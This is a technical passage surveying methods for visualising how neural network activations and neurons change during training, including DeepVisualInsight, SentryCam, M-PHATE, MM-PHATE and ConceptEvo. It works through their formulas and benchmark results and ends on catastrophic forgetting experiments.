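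A two-dimensional view cannot show every change in ten dimensions. If four classes sit at the corners of a square, an example split evenly between one pair of opposite corners appears in the centre, and so does an example split evenly between the other pair. An example that went from the first state to the second during training would not appear to move. The Grand Tour deals with this by slowly rotating the data through all possible views. Because the rotation also moves the points, users have to stop it and step through the epochs in a fixed view to isolate the effect of training. They can also drag the class points to create their own view.

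In the MNIST network, the 1s jumped to their correct corner at epoch 14 and the 7s at epoch 21. The overall error curve flattened and then dropped at about these times, but the reason wasn't visible in the curve. The jumps were hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP maps because all the points moved between epochs. Plotting a separate error curve for each digit also reveals the jumps, as Li, Zhao and Scheidegger point out, but only if you think to do it.

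Another view showed Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most of the points near its edges, so the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. UMAP separated the shoes but did not distinguish confusion between two classes from confusion among three.

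On CIFAR-10, most training images settled in their class corners, while test images kept moving back and forth until the last epoch (99). On MNIST, both sets settled after about 50 epochs. The continued movement of the CIFAR-10 test images is a sign of overfitting that a single map of the final epoch would miss.

These views work well because each output stands for a class. Neurons in a hidden layer have no such obvious meaning, and there may be hundreds of them. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger accept that t-SNE or UMAP may be better for finding clusters.

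### Aligning the maps and drawing the flow

Cantareira and colleagues compromise between separate maps and a fixed view. They place the examples for all checkpoints together by minimising

$$E = \lambda E_{\text{stress}} + (1-\lambda)E_{\text{alignment}}.$$

The stress term penalises differences between distances on a map and distances in the activations, while the alignment term penalises differences between the maps. λ is set to 0.5, and the examples' movements are then summarised as a vector field, a grid of arrows showing the typical direction and speed at each place.

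The networks had the same design as those of Rauber and colleagues and were recorded at epochs 0, 5, 10 and 100. On MNIST, the arrows pointed outwards as the classes separated. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the arrows were faint and disorganised, and the network's accuracy fell from 35.55% at epoch 10 to 28.03% at epoch 100. Movements in opposite directions cancel out, so the arrows can be faint even when the examples are moving. The field gives a good overview but is poorly suited to following a single image.

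Alignment can also make a pattern from late in training appear in an early map. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the MNIST digits were separate at epoch 0 even with very small values of λ. As the formula is written, though, a small λ strengthens the alignment, so this check does not rule out the problem. Rauber and colleagues measured 83.78% in an untrained network without alignment, which is better evidence that the separation was real.

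### DeepVisualInsight

All these methods place only the examples that you give them. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also colours the space between the examples to show which class the network would predict there. For each epoch, it trains a second, smaller network called an autoencoder. The encoder φ turns an example's activations into a position on the plane, and the decoder ψ turns any position back into activations. In the paper's experiments, the activations were the 512 numbers that the image classifier ResNet18 computes just before its output layer.

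To colour a spot *y* on the plane, the tool computes ψ(*y*), passes the result through the classifier's output layer, and uses the colour of the highest-scoring class. It leaves the spot white if the top two classes score nearly the same. The white bands are therefore decision boundaries, and the network misclassifies any example whose own colour differs from its background. The plane corresponds to a curved sheet in a 512-dimensional space, so it cannot show what the network would predict away from that sheet.

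Yang and colleagues require four properties of such a picture:

1. Examples keep their nearest neighbours. For *N* examples, the score is the average share of the *k* nearest neighbours in the activations, $N_k(x_i)$, that are also among the *k* nearest on the plane, $N_k(y_i)$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}.$$

2. Examples keep their nearest points on the decision boundary. The tool makes these boundary points by blending two images from different classes and searching for a mixture that leaves the classifier undecided.
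3. Encoding and then decoding an example gives back nearly the same activations. Errors count for more if they affect the scores of the two leading classes.
4. An example that keeps its neighbours from one epoch to the next stays in nearly the same place.

To achieve the fourth property, each autoencoder starts from the weights of the previous one and pays a penalty for changing them:

$$L_t = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\Big)\,\lVert W_t - W_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

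Here $s_i$ is the share of example *i*'s neighbours that it has kept since the previous epoch, and $W_t$ is the autoencoder's weights at epoch *t*. If the examples keep 90% of their neighbours on average, the penalty for changing the weights is nine times as large as if they keep 10%.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepVisualInsight on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On training images, t-SNE kept neighbours together much better than DeepVisualInsight did. UMAP was about equal to DeepVisualInsight on neighbours but clearly worse on boundary points. For the fourth property, they computed the correlation between the share of neighbours an example kept and the distance it moved on the plane, where a more negative value is better. The values for test images were:

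| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, continued from the previous epoch | −0.448 | −0.578 | −0.613 |
| DeepVisualInsight without the penalty | −0.460 | −0.466 | −0.286 |
| DeepVisualInsight | −0.498 | −0.611 | −0.632 |

The penalty helps, especially on Fashion-MNIST, but the advantage over UMAP is small. Even with the best correlation, changes in neighbours leave much of the movement on the screen unexplained.

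DeepVisualInsight took 793 seconds to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 for UMAP and 208 for t-SNE. But once trained, it took 0.016 seconds to draw new data, while UMAP took about 1,820 seconds.

Yang and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier on the result. Correctly labelled images moved smoothly into the region of their label within the first few epochs. Mislabelled images stayed in the region of their original class until the middle of training or later, and moved to the region of their false label only near the end. A late move is therefore a reason to check an image's label. But Yang and colleagues knew which labels were false and coloured those points black. They do not report how many a user would find without the colouring, or how many correctly labelled but difficult images move just as late. The classifier's training accuracy was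 also only 88.44% at epoch 200, so it is unclear how many of the false labels it had learned.

A second case followed a cat photograph during adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered slightly to fool it. As ten altered images near the cat correctly moved into the dog region, the cat moved with them and was misclassified as a dog. Over the three iterations shown, accuracy on altered images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The map shows how this trade-off affected a single image, which can't be seen from the accuracy figures.

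DeepVisualInsight's developers soon found faults in it. *Temporality Spatialization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 image that moved back and forth on the map between epochs 97 and 100, although its activations and neighbours had not changed. A new region for birds also appeared next to the cats, although the bird images in it had not actually come any closer to the cats. Other images stood still on the map while their activations changed a lot. This can happen because the penalty uses the average over all examples, so when most of them are stable, it also holds in place the few whose activations change.

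Their replacement, TimeVis, fits one autoencoder to all the epochs at once. It links each example to its neighbours in the same epoch and to itself in nearby epochs, then trains the autoencoder to keep linked points close together. Yang and colleagues report that it reflects movement more faithfully and runs 15 times faster. Like the joint t-SNE map, though, it can only be used after training is over.

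### Updating the map during training

*Neural Surveillance* (Yang and Dong, 2024) presents SentryCam, a tool that draws each checkpoint soon after it appears. Like TimeVis, it links the current examples to their neighbours, but it compares them with only a few past epochs. At epoch 100, for example, it uses epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, doubling the distance back each time. The recent epochs keep the map steady from one drawing to the next, and the older ones limit slow drift. The number of past epochs used grows only with the logarithm of the training time. SentryCam also leaves out some examples when the data are dense enough.

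The strength of a link across time is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which depends on their direction but not their size. For example, activations of (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as identical. These links therefore don't show overall growth in the activations, which is sensible if that growth is unimportant.

Yang and Dong tested SentryCam on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), and on Food-101, which has larger photographs of 101 dishes. They used convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design for image networks. The average times for the convolutional networks, in seconds, were as follows:

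| Dataset | Training time per epoch | Delay, DeepVisualInsight | Delay, TimeVis | Delay, SentryCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 12,374 | 5,083 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.0 | 14,648 | 7,180 | 61.3 |
| Food-101 | 237.6 | 5,171 | 8,889 | 234.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the delay between a checkpoint appearing and its map being ready is 188 times shorter with SentryCam than with DeepVisualInsight. DeepVisualInsight needed 112.6 seconds to draw each map, which is less than twice as long as SentryCam. Its delay came mostly from a growing queue, because it must finish each map before starting the next. SentryCam also takes longer to draw a CIFAR-10 map than the network takes to train for an epoch, so it can avoid a queue only by skipping checkpoints or drawing several maps at once. On Food-101, it keeps up with training without doing either.

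SentryCam's extra speed does not seem to reduce its fidelity much. In Yang and Dong's charts, it keeps neighbouring examples together at least about as well as TimeVis and DeepVisualInsight do. To check how well each map shows an example's movement during training, they ranked the other epochs by how far the example was from its current state, once using the activations and once using the map. They then correlated the two rankings. SentryCam did about as well as TimeVis on this test, and both generally did much better than DeepVisualInsight.

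The exception was a convolutional network on Food-101, where DeepVisualInsight scored higher than SentryCam for movement even though its map had collapsed into one long, unusable streak.

Yang and Dong's main case study is about forgetting rather than wrong labels. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, introducing the digits in five successive groups, and tried two methods of protecting earlier learning. They concluded from the maps that the first group was affected most, but the accuracies don't support this. With one method, accuracy was 94.3% on the first group and 82.8% on the third. With the other, it was 60.8% and 60.7%. Clusters can lose their shape on a map while the network still classifies their members correctly, so a map like this needs to be read alongside the accuracies.

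### Work from 2025 and 2026

Work on tools of this kind continues. *DynaVis*, a code repository from code-philia, builds on the TimeVis software and is meant to capture movement in the activations more accurately. *An In-Situ Visual Analytics Framework for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for analysing data in situ, that is, as the program produces them.

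Many researchers still use simpler plots. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows PCA plots of the vectors a network learns for a set of entities, with one plot per chosen epoch. The vectors overlap at first and later form an orderly arrangement that reflects the relations between the entities. The plots are good evidence that order appears, but if the axes are recomputed for each epoch, they can flip or rotate between plots, so the series doesn't reliably show how a single entity moves.

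*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) trains an autoencoder with an extra reward for making its first two axes correlate with two quantities from the task. This keeps the axes consistent, so the plots can be compared across epochs. However, the plots will tend to look organised by those two quantities because the training rewards that arrangement.

The choice of projection can also change the apparent shape of what a network has learned. *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (2025) follows the vectors that a network learns for points on a grid. In UMAP projections, the vectors start as a ball, unfold into a U-shaped surface and end as a flat sheet. In the original 128 dimensions, however, the final surface is curved, with its variance spread over about five principal components. UMAP showed the grid more accurately than PCA did, but flattened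 the curve.

*TopoAlign* (2026) matches groups of examples instead of single points. It compares two versions of the language model BERT, one fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) for two epochs and the other for six, and finds 78 matching pairs of groups. Some groups with a single label had split by the sixth epoch, which the paper describes as a possible sign of overfitting. But the SVHN digits split because the images came in two kinds, so the members of a divided group need inspecting before the split is attributed to overfitting.

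*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) tracks geometric measures of the activations through training instead of drawing a map, and finds that their early course helps to predict whether training will succeed. In the worst case, the activations have rank one from the first recorded epoch onward, so every example produces a multiple of the same pattern. On a map of the examples, this would look like a streak, like the one DeepVisualInsight drew for Food-101. That streak came from DeepVisualInsight's way of drawing the map, since SentryCam found distinct clusters in the same network. Measuring the rank directly would have shown whether the activations had collapsed, without the need for a second map.

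## How can every neuron's path through training be drawn in one picture?

Projecting all the checkpoints together can show how examples move through training, but it works poorly for neurons. A network usually changes little between consecutive epochs, so the closest match to a neuron's response profile is often the same neuron one epoch earlier or later. A method that prioritises close neighbours, such as t-SNE, then tends to draw each neuron as a separate thread, and the arrangement of the threads shows little about which neurons respond alike.

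Gigante and colleagues developed Multislice PHATE, or M-PHATE, to show how neurons relate to each other and how each one changes during training. Each point in the picture is one neuron at one epoch. The method links different neurons at the same epoch by one rule and the same neuron at different epochs by another. It then places two points close together if random walks starting from them tend to end up in the same places.

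### Links within an epoch and across epochs

Let $T(\tau,i)$ be the z-scored response profile of neuron *i* at epoch τ. Each link has an affinity, which is near 1 for similar profiles and near 0 for dissimilar ones. For two neurons *i* and *j* at the same epoch, the affinity is

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\tau,j)\big)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\rVert^{\alpha}}{\sigma_{\tau,i}^{\alpha}}\right).$$

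The bandwidth $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ sets how far away another profile can be and still count as similar. It equals the distance from neuron *i* to its *k*th nearest neighbour at that epoch, and Gigante and colleagues use *k* = 2 and α = 5. At this distance the affinity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. At half the distance it is 0.97, and at one and a half times the distance it is 0.0005, so a link is practically either present or absent.

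The adaptive bandwidth is small for a neuron in a tight group and large for an isolated one. As a result, even a neuron that does not closely resemble any other keeps links to its two nearest neighbours, and every part of the picture stays connected to the rest.

For the same neuron at two epochs τ and υ, the affinity is

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,i)\big)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\rVert^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}}\right).$$

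Here M-PHATE uses a single bandwidth ε for the whole network. It is the average, over every neuron at every epoch, of the distance to the 25th most similar profile that the same neuron has at other epochs. With a fixed bandwidth, a neuron that changes quickly has weak links to its own past, while one that hardly changes has strong links to many epochs. If the bandwidth adapted to each neuron, fast and slow neurons could appear to change at the same rate.

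This formula calculates affinity without using the epoch numbers. If a neuron returned at epoch 200 to the profile it had at epoch 20, its affinity with its earlier self would be 1, and its path would loop back. The points appear in time order only if the neurons change gradually.

Every other pair gets an affinity of zero. For example, neuron 5 at epoch 10 has no direct link to neuron 8 at epoch 11, even if their profiles are identical. Earlier research on changing networks had already linked each point to itself over time. Gigante and colleagues contrast M-PHATE, where the weight of this link depends on how much the neuron has changed, with an earlier method that used fixed weights.

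### From links to positions

Adaptive bandwidths make the table of affinities lopsided. Suppose neuron X sits in a group and its second-nearest neighbour is 1 unit away. Neuron Y is isolated, and its second-nearest neighbour is X, 4 units away. Calculated with Y's bandwidth, their affinity is 0.37. With X's bandwidth it is $\exp(-4^5)$, which is practically zero. M-PHATE averages the two to get 0.18. For the whole table, this means replacing *K* with

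$$K'=\tfrac12\,(K+K^{\mathsf T}).$$

Dividing each row of *K′* by its sum gives a table *P* whose rows each add up to 1. Its entries are the probabilities for a random walk, in which a walker moves from one point to another with a probability proportional to their affinity. The table $P^t$, the product of *t* copies of *P*, gives the probabilities of where the walker will be after *t* steps.

PHATE, the general method on which M-PHATE builds, compares points by these probabilities. The distance between points *a* and *b* is

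$$\Phi_t(a,b)=\big\lVert \log P^t(a)-\log P^t(b)\big\rVert,$$

where $P^t(a)$ is the row of probabilities for a walker that starts at *a*. Taking logarithms means that ratios matter. The difference between 0.001 and 0.002 counts for as much as the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, so places that a walker rarely reaches still affect the distance, which helps to preserve the overall layout.

The number of steps, *t*, also matters. After very few steps, a walker has reached only nearby points, and noise in individual links has a large effect. After very many steps, the starting point makes no difference, all the rows of $P^t$ become the same, and every point would land in the same spot. PHATE chooses *t* automatically from a curve of the von Neumann entropy, which roughly measures how much distinct structure remains after *t* steps. It picks the bend where the curve stops falling steeply and starts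 falling slowly. Finally, MDS turns the distances $\Phi_t$ into a drawing in two or three dimensions.

### Two neurons at two epochs

A case with two neurons and two epochs is small enough to calculate by hand. The affinities have to be invented, because with only two neurons each one's bandwidth would equal the distance between them, and the affinity would always be 0.37. Suppose the two neurons have an affinity of 0.2 at epoch 1 and 0.6 at epoch 2, and each neuron has an affinity of 0.4 with itself across the two epochs. In the order neuron 1 at epoch 1, neuron 2 at epoch 1, neuron 1 at epoch 2, neuron 2 at epoch 2, the table is

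$$K'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0.4&0\\0.2&1&0&0.4\\0.4&0&1&0.6\\0&0.4&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros belong to pairs that differ in both neuron and epoch. The rows add up to 1.6, 1.6, 2 and 2, and dividing by these sums gives

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.125&0.25&0\\0.125&0.625&0&0.25\\0.2&0&0.5&0.3\\0&0.2&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A walker cannot go from neuron 1 at epoch 1 to neuron 2 at epoch 2 in one step, but it can in two. It can switch neurons and then epochs, with probability 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.031, or epochs and then neurons, with probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, for a total of 0.106. The second route is more likely because the neurons are more alike at epoch 2. M-PHATE therefore relates different neurons at different epochs, but only through intermediate points.

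The full first row of $P^2$ is (0.456, 0.156, 0.281, 0.106). Calculating the other rows in the same way and comparing them gives the distances below. The last column uses square roots of the probabilities instead of logarithms.

| Pair of points | Distance with logarithms | Distance with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2, both at epoch 1 | 2.05 | 0.49 |
| Neurons 1 and 2, both at epoch 2 | 1.43 | 0.28 |
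| Either neuron at epoch 1 and itself at epoch 2 | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| One neuron at epoch 1 and the other at epoch 2 | 2.16 | 0.49 |

With logarithms, MDS can draw these four points almost exactly as a trapezoid that is narrower at epoch 2. Joining each neuron's two points with a line shows two converging paths, which matches the invented affinities.

The square-root column matters because Gigante and colleagues give the formula with logarithms but list γ = 0 among their settings. According to the *PHATE* software documentation, γ = 1 gives the logarithm and γ = 0 gives a square root, so their pictures seem to use square roots. In the small example, the gap between the neurons shrinks by 30% with logarithms and by 43% with square roots. Both versions show the neurons converging, but this setting partly determines how strong the convergence looks.

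### A drawing of 57,600 points

Gigante and colleagues demonstrate M-PHATE on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST for 300 epochs. By the end of training, the network correctly classified 96% of the validation images (images held back from training). In the drawing, the points run in order of epoch, with large jumps early in training and small ones later. In the later epochs, neurons that respond most strongly to the same digit begin to gather, and they often come from different layers.

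The 192 neurons and 300 epochs make 57,600 points, so a table of all their affinities has about 3.3 billion entries. Only about 28 million of these, less than 1%, can be non-zero. For *m* neurons and *n* epochs, links within epochs account for $nm^2$ entries (11.1 million here) and links across epochs account for $mn^2$ (17.3 million). Doubling both *m* and *n* multiplies the number of entries that can be non-zero by eight and the size of the full table by sixteen.

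The zeros save less work than these figures suggest. As in the small example, a walker can get from any point to any other in two steps, so in principle all 3.3 billion entries of $P^2$ are non-zero. To avoid calculating them all, PHATE can group the points into landmarks, lay out the landmarks, and then position the individual points by their links to them. Gigante and colleagues used 3,000 landmarks, or about one for every 19 points, which probably loses some fine detail.

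Long training runs are the main difficulty, since the number of links across epochs grows with the square of *n*. Yang and Dong's tool SentryCam, which draws examples, avoids this by linking each epoch to only a few earlier ones at doubling distances. If M-PHATE did the same, each point in the MNIST drawing would need at most eight links to its own past, and the number of entries would fall from 17.3 million to under a million. But M-PHATE would no longer detect when a neuron returned to a state it had been in at one of the skipped epochs.

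### How far to trust the drawing

As in the tests of DeepVisualInsight, Gigante and colleagues checked the drawing by measuring neighbourhood preservation, the share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that it keeps in the drawing. They calculated one score within epochs, comparing each neuron with the other neurons at the same epoch, and another across epochs, comparing each neuron with itself at other epochs. They also calculated the rank correlation between how fast the neurons move in the drawing and how fast the validation loss (the network's error on the validation images) changes.

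The table shows some results for the MNIST network. "Standard" means that the method received all 57,600 points without any special treatment of neurons and epochs. The last column gives the calculated score for a random arrangement. For example, 10 of the other 191 neurons is about 5%.

| Measure | M-PHATE | t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | Standard PHATE | Standard t-SNE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
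| Within epochs, *k* = 10 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Within epochs, *k* = 40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Across epochs, *k* = 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Across epochs, *k* = 40 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with change in loss | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0 |

Standard t-SNE follows each neuron through time as well as M-PHATE does, but it places different neurons relative to each other no better than chance. This is probably because its default settings use about 30 neighbours per point, and with 300 epochs, nearly all of those neighbours can be the same neuron at other epochs. Standard PHATE is no better within epochs. Adding M-PHATE's links to t-SNE doubles its score, but combining the links with PHATE gives the best result.

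A score of 0.26 is five times what chance would give, but it means that only about a quarter of the ten neurons drawn nearest to a given neuron are among the ten most similar to it by response profile. Two neighbouring points are therefore poor evidence that those two neurons respond alike, and the only way to find out is to compare their profiles. Larger groups are more reliable, though even at *k* = 40, a fifth of the network, fewer than half of the neighbours match. The scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the drawing is more accurate late in training, when the groups appear.

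The path of a single neuron is much more reliable, probably because of the settings. The across-epoch bandwidth gives a typical point about 25 links of 0.37 or more to its own past and future. Within its epoch, it has only two such links of its own, plus any from neurons that count it as a neighbour. A random walker therefore mostly moves along one neuron's path. The *M-PHATE* software has a separate setting for each kind of connection, and its page describes tuning as a balance between the two. A user who cares mostly about groups could allow more neighbours within an epoch, though this would presumably make the paths somewhat less reliable.

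The correlation of 0.81 with the change in loss means that long steps in the drawing generally coincide with rapid learning. This is a fairly easy test, since the network's activations and its loss both tend to change quickly at first and slowly later. But standard t-SNE fails it completely, so its step lengths don't show how quickly the network was learning. All these numbers come from one small network, and the competing methods used mostly default settings.

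### Adding time-steps for recurrent networks

M-PHATE assumes that a neuron gives one activation per example, but a neuron in a recurrent network gives many, because the network reads a sequence one time-step at a time. At each step, the network uses the same weights to combine the new input with its own previous activations. A neuron can respond quite differently to the start of a sequence than to the end.

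In *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024), Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues extend the method to such networks. MM-PHATE, as they call it, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It adds a fourth dimension to the activation tensor for time-steps, and each point in the drawing is one neuron at one time-step of one epoch. Two different neurons are linked only if they share both the epoch and the time-step, while each neuron is linked to itself at all other time-steps and epochs. Mathematically, this is M-PHATE with each combination of epoch and time-step treated as a separate epoch, and Xie and colleagues run it with the M-PHATE software.

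The number of points and links rises steeply. Xie and colleagues trained one network of 20 neurons on sequences of 600 time-steps for 200 epochs. That makes 2.4 million points, and the links between neurons and themselves would total 288 billion. They instead kept 100 evenly spaced time-steps, the first 29 epochs and every fifth epoch after that. This leaves about 127,000 points and 800 million links, which is still a lot for such a small network. Short-lived changes between the sampled epochs will be missing from the picture.

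### A test with a known answer

With a real network, nobody knows in advance what the drawing ought to look like. Xie and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from a system whose behaviour is known, the Hopf bifurcation. A point (*x*, *y*) moves in the plane according to

$$\dot x=\mu x-\omega y-(x^2+y^2)x,\qquad \dot y=\omega x+\mu y-(x^2+y^2)y,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The point circles the origin at speed ω, and its distance *r* from the origin changes at the rate $\mu r-r^3$. If μ is negative, *r* shrinks to zero and the point spirals into the origin. If μ is positive, *r* settles where $\mu r=r^3$, so the point ends up going round a circle of radius √μ. The behaviour changes from one kind to the other as μ passes through zero.

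Each of ten artificial neurons output the point's position as a single number, with some noise. For six of them, μ rose from −1 to 2 over the artificial epochs, so about a third of the way through, their system changed from spiralling inwards to circling. For the other four, μ stayed at −1.

MM-PHATE drew the later epochs of the first group as a single coherent loop, with the epochs in order. PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and two other standard methods mostly drew families of loops that grew with the circle's radius, and they mixed the two groups of neurons. Xie and colleagues conclude that MM-PHATE represents the underlying behaviour, while the standard methods mainly represent the size of the activations.

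Some of MM-PHATE's advantage in this comparison may come from z-scoring alone. MM-PHATE z-scores each neuron's activations at every time-step and epoch, which removes differences in size. Xie and colleagues describe subtracting the mean from the Hopf data before giving it to PCA and t-SNE, but don't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Running PCA on z-scored activations would show how much of the advantage comes from z-scoring.

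They also compared the Hopf system with the pitchfork bifurcation, in which the point settles on one of two branches instead of going round a circle. MM-PHATE separated the neurons driven by the two systems, and still did so after a smooth warp moved each point (*x*, *y*) in both systems to (*x* + 0.15*xy*, *y* + 0.15*x*²).

The third test was a control, in which Xie and colleagues copied the same Hopf trajectories to two groups of neurons and warped only one copy. MM-PHATE separated these groups too, although their underlying behaviour was identical, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that warping has some effect on the method. MM-PHATE still preserved the loop under warping better than PCA or t-SNE did. The control also weakens the pitchfork result, because it shows that a mild change of coordinates is enough to separate two groups. A gap between groups is therefore not sufficient evidence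 that they behave differently, and the shapes of their paths are better evidence.

Xie and colleagues measured neighbourhood preservation for the real 20-neuron network, which classifies reaching movements from recordings of a monkey's brain. The random scores were again calculated.

| Measure | MM-PHATE | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between neurons at one time-step, *k* = 5 | 0.621 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.291 | 0.26 |
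| Between neurons at one time-step, *k* = 10 | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.53 |
| Between time-steps for one neuron, *k* = 10 | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.796 | 0.10 |

The gap between MM-PHATE's 0.757 and M-PHATE's 0.26 overstates the improvement, because each neuron here has only 19 others around it, so a random arrangement would get more than half of its ten neighbours right. With scores rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, MM-PHATE scores 0.49, t-SNE scores 0.30, and M-PHATE on the MNIST network scores 0.22. MM-PHATE also had a third dimension in which to place the points. It is clearly ahead of the alternatives on this network, by a wider margin than the raw scores at *k* = 10 suggest, but it achieves only about half of the possible improvement over chance.

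### Placing neurons by the images that activate them

M-PHATE cannot put two separately trained networks in one picture, because it links each neuron to itself over time, and a neuron in one network has no known counterpart in the other. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* with a system called ConceptEvo. If two neurons respond most strongly to the same images, ConceptEvo treats them as detecting the same thing, whichever network or epoch they come from.

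The system starts with one fully trained network as a reference. For each of its neurons, it finds the ten images that activate the neuron most strongly. It then samples pairs of neurons that have an image in common and learns a list of 30 numbers, or vector, for every neuron. For a pair *n* and *m*, it minimises

$$-\log s(v_n\cdot v_m)-\sum_{r}\log\big(1-s(v_n\cdot v_r)\big)-\sum_{r}\log\big(1-s(v_m\cdot v_r)\big),$$

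where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the neurons *r* are three chosen at random. The first term pulls the pair's vectors together, and the other two push both away from the random neurons. Pairs that share more images appear more often in the sample, so they end up closer.

Next, ConceptEvo gives each image a vector, chosen so that the average over a neuron's ten images is as close as possible to the neuron's vector. It can then place a neuron from any other network or epoch by averaging the vectors of the ten images that activate it most strongly. UMAP reduces the vectors from 30 dimensions to two so they can be drawn.

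In the toy example with cats and dogs, the later neurons A and B both respond most to the cats, and C responds most to the dogs. ConceptEvo would put A and B together and C somewhere else. The z-scored distance also separates them this way, but 1 − |*r*| does not. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things, such as car wheels and dog faces, lands between the group of neurons for one and the group for the other.

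ConceptEvo has an advantage over M-PHATE because it fixes the image vectors in advance. A neuron whose top ten images stay the same keeps exactly the same vector, and adding a checkpoint does not change the vectors from earlier ones. However, each neuron's vector depends only on those ten images, fewer than one in 10,000 of the roughly 120,000 that Park and colleagues used. A small change in activations could replace several of the ten and move the neuron, even if its responses to the other images had barely changed. Such a change would have little effect in M-PHATE, which compares responses to the whole probe set.

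The picture also depends on the reference network. An image gets a vector directly only if it is among the top ten for some neuron in that network. ConceptEvo estimates vectors for other images from the neurons they activate in common, but these neurons belong to the reference network too. If another network learned to detect something that no neuron in the reference network detects, the neurons responsible might well appear in a misleading place. Park and colleagues chose a fully trained reference network to cover as many concepts as possible.

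The preparation took up to three and a half hours on one graphics processor, but is needed only once. Placing the neurons of a new checkpoint took about an hour. ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, took 1.56 hours to train for one epoch, so the drawing could keep up with training.

Park and colleagues tested the groups on 260 people recruited online. Each question showed six neurons, represented by pieces of the images that activated them most. Five came from one ConceptEvo group and the sixth was a random intruder, and participants had to pick out the neurons that seemed similar. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of group members from intruders, was 0.90 for groups within the reference network. It was only slightly lower, at 0.86, for groups drawn from different networks and epochs. These results show that the groups make sense to people, but because a random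 intruder is often easy to spot, they don't show that ConceptEvo can distinguish two similar concepts.

ConceptEvo also estimates which changes in neurons matter for recognising a given class. For each image of the class, it calculates whether the change in a neuron's activations between two epochs would raise the network's score for that class. The neuron's importance is the share of images for which the score would rise. For bow ties, one neuron that had changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands had an importance of 0.92. Park and colleagues explained this surprising result by checking the photographs, over 70% of which showed a person wearing the bow tie.

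To check these estimates, they took three networks, reset a quarter of the neurons in a layer to their earlier activations, and measured the accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they reset the quarter with the highest importance. It fell less for a random quarter, and sometimes rose for the least important quarter. This is good evidence for the importance scores, but it does not test the drawing, because the scores are calculated from the activations and the network's output, not from the neurons' positions on the map.

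## What have these pictures shown about forgetting, generalisation and recurrent networks?

A network that learns one task and then another often becomes much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rising errors on the old task reveal the problem but not what happened to the neurons. Gigante and colleagues used M-PHATE, which draws each neuron's path through training, to investigate this. They then used it to study generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on data it has not trained on.

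### Five tasks in sequence

Their forgetting experiment uses Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. The network has two hidden layers of 400 neurons. It learns to tell apart the two digits in one pair, and after four epochs it moves on to the next pair. There are three scenarios:

- In task learning, each pair of digits has its own two outputs, and the current task determines which two count.
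- In domain learning, all five pairs share two outputs, so each output has to stand for a different digit in each task.
- In class learning, there are ten outputs and no indication of the task. This is the hardest scenario, because the best strategy during any one task is never to answer with a digit from another.

Gigante and colleagues trained the network with Adam, with Adagrad and with naive rehearsal. Adam and Adagrad are standard algorithms for adjusting the weights. Naive rehearsal also uses Adam, but half of each batch consists of stored examples from earlier tasks.

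In the M-PHATE drawings, the best networks tended to keep their arrangement of neurons when the task changed. With Adam alone, the arrangement often collapsed and many neurons' paths crossed. The collapse was worse in the first hidden layer than in the second. The second layer changed mostly in the first two or three of the 16 recordings made during each task, while the first layer kept changing throughout.

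### Do groups of neurons survive a change of task?

To measure this, Gigante and colleagues sorted the neurons into groups by their positions in the drawing before and after each change of task. They then compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index takes every pair of neurons and checks whether the groupings agree about it, either by putting the pair together both times or by separating it both times. The index is the share of pairs on which they agree. The adjusted version corrects for agreement by chance:

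$$\text{adjusted index}=\frac{\text{Rand index}-\text{Rand index expected by chance}}{1-\text{Rand index expected by chance}}.$$

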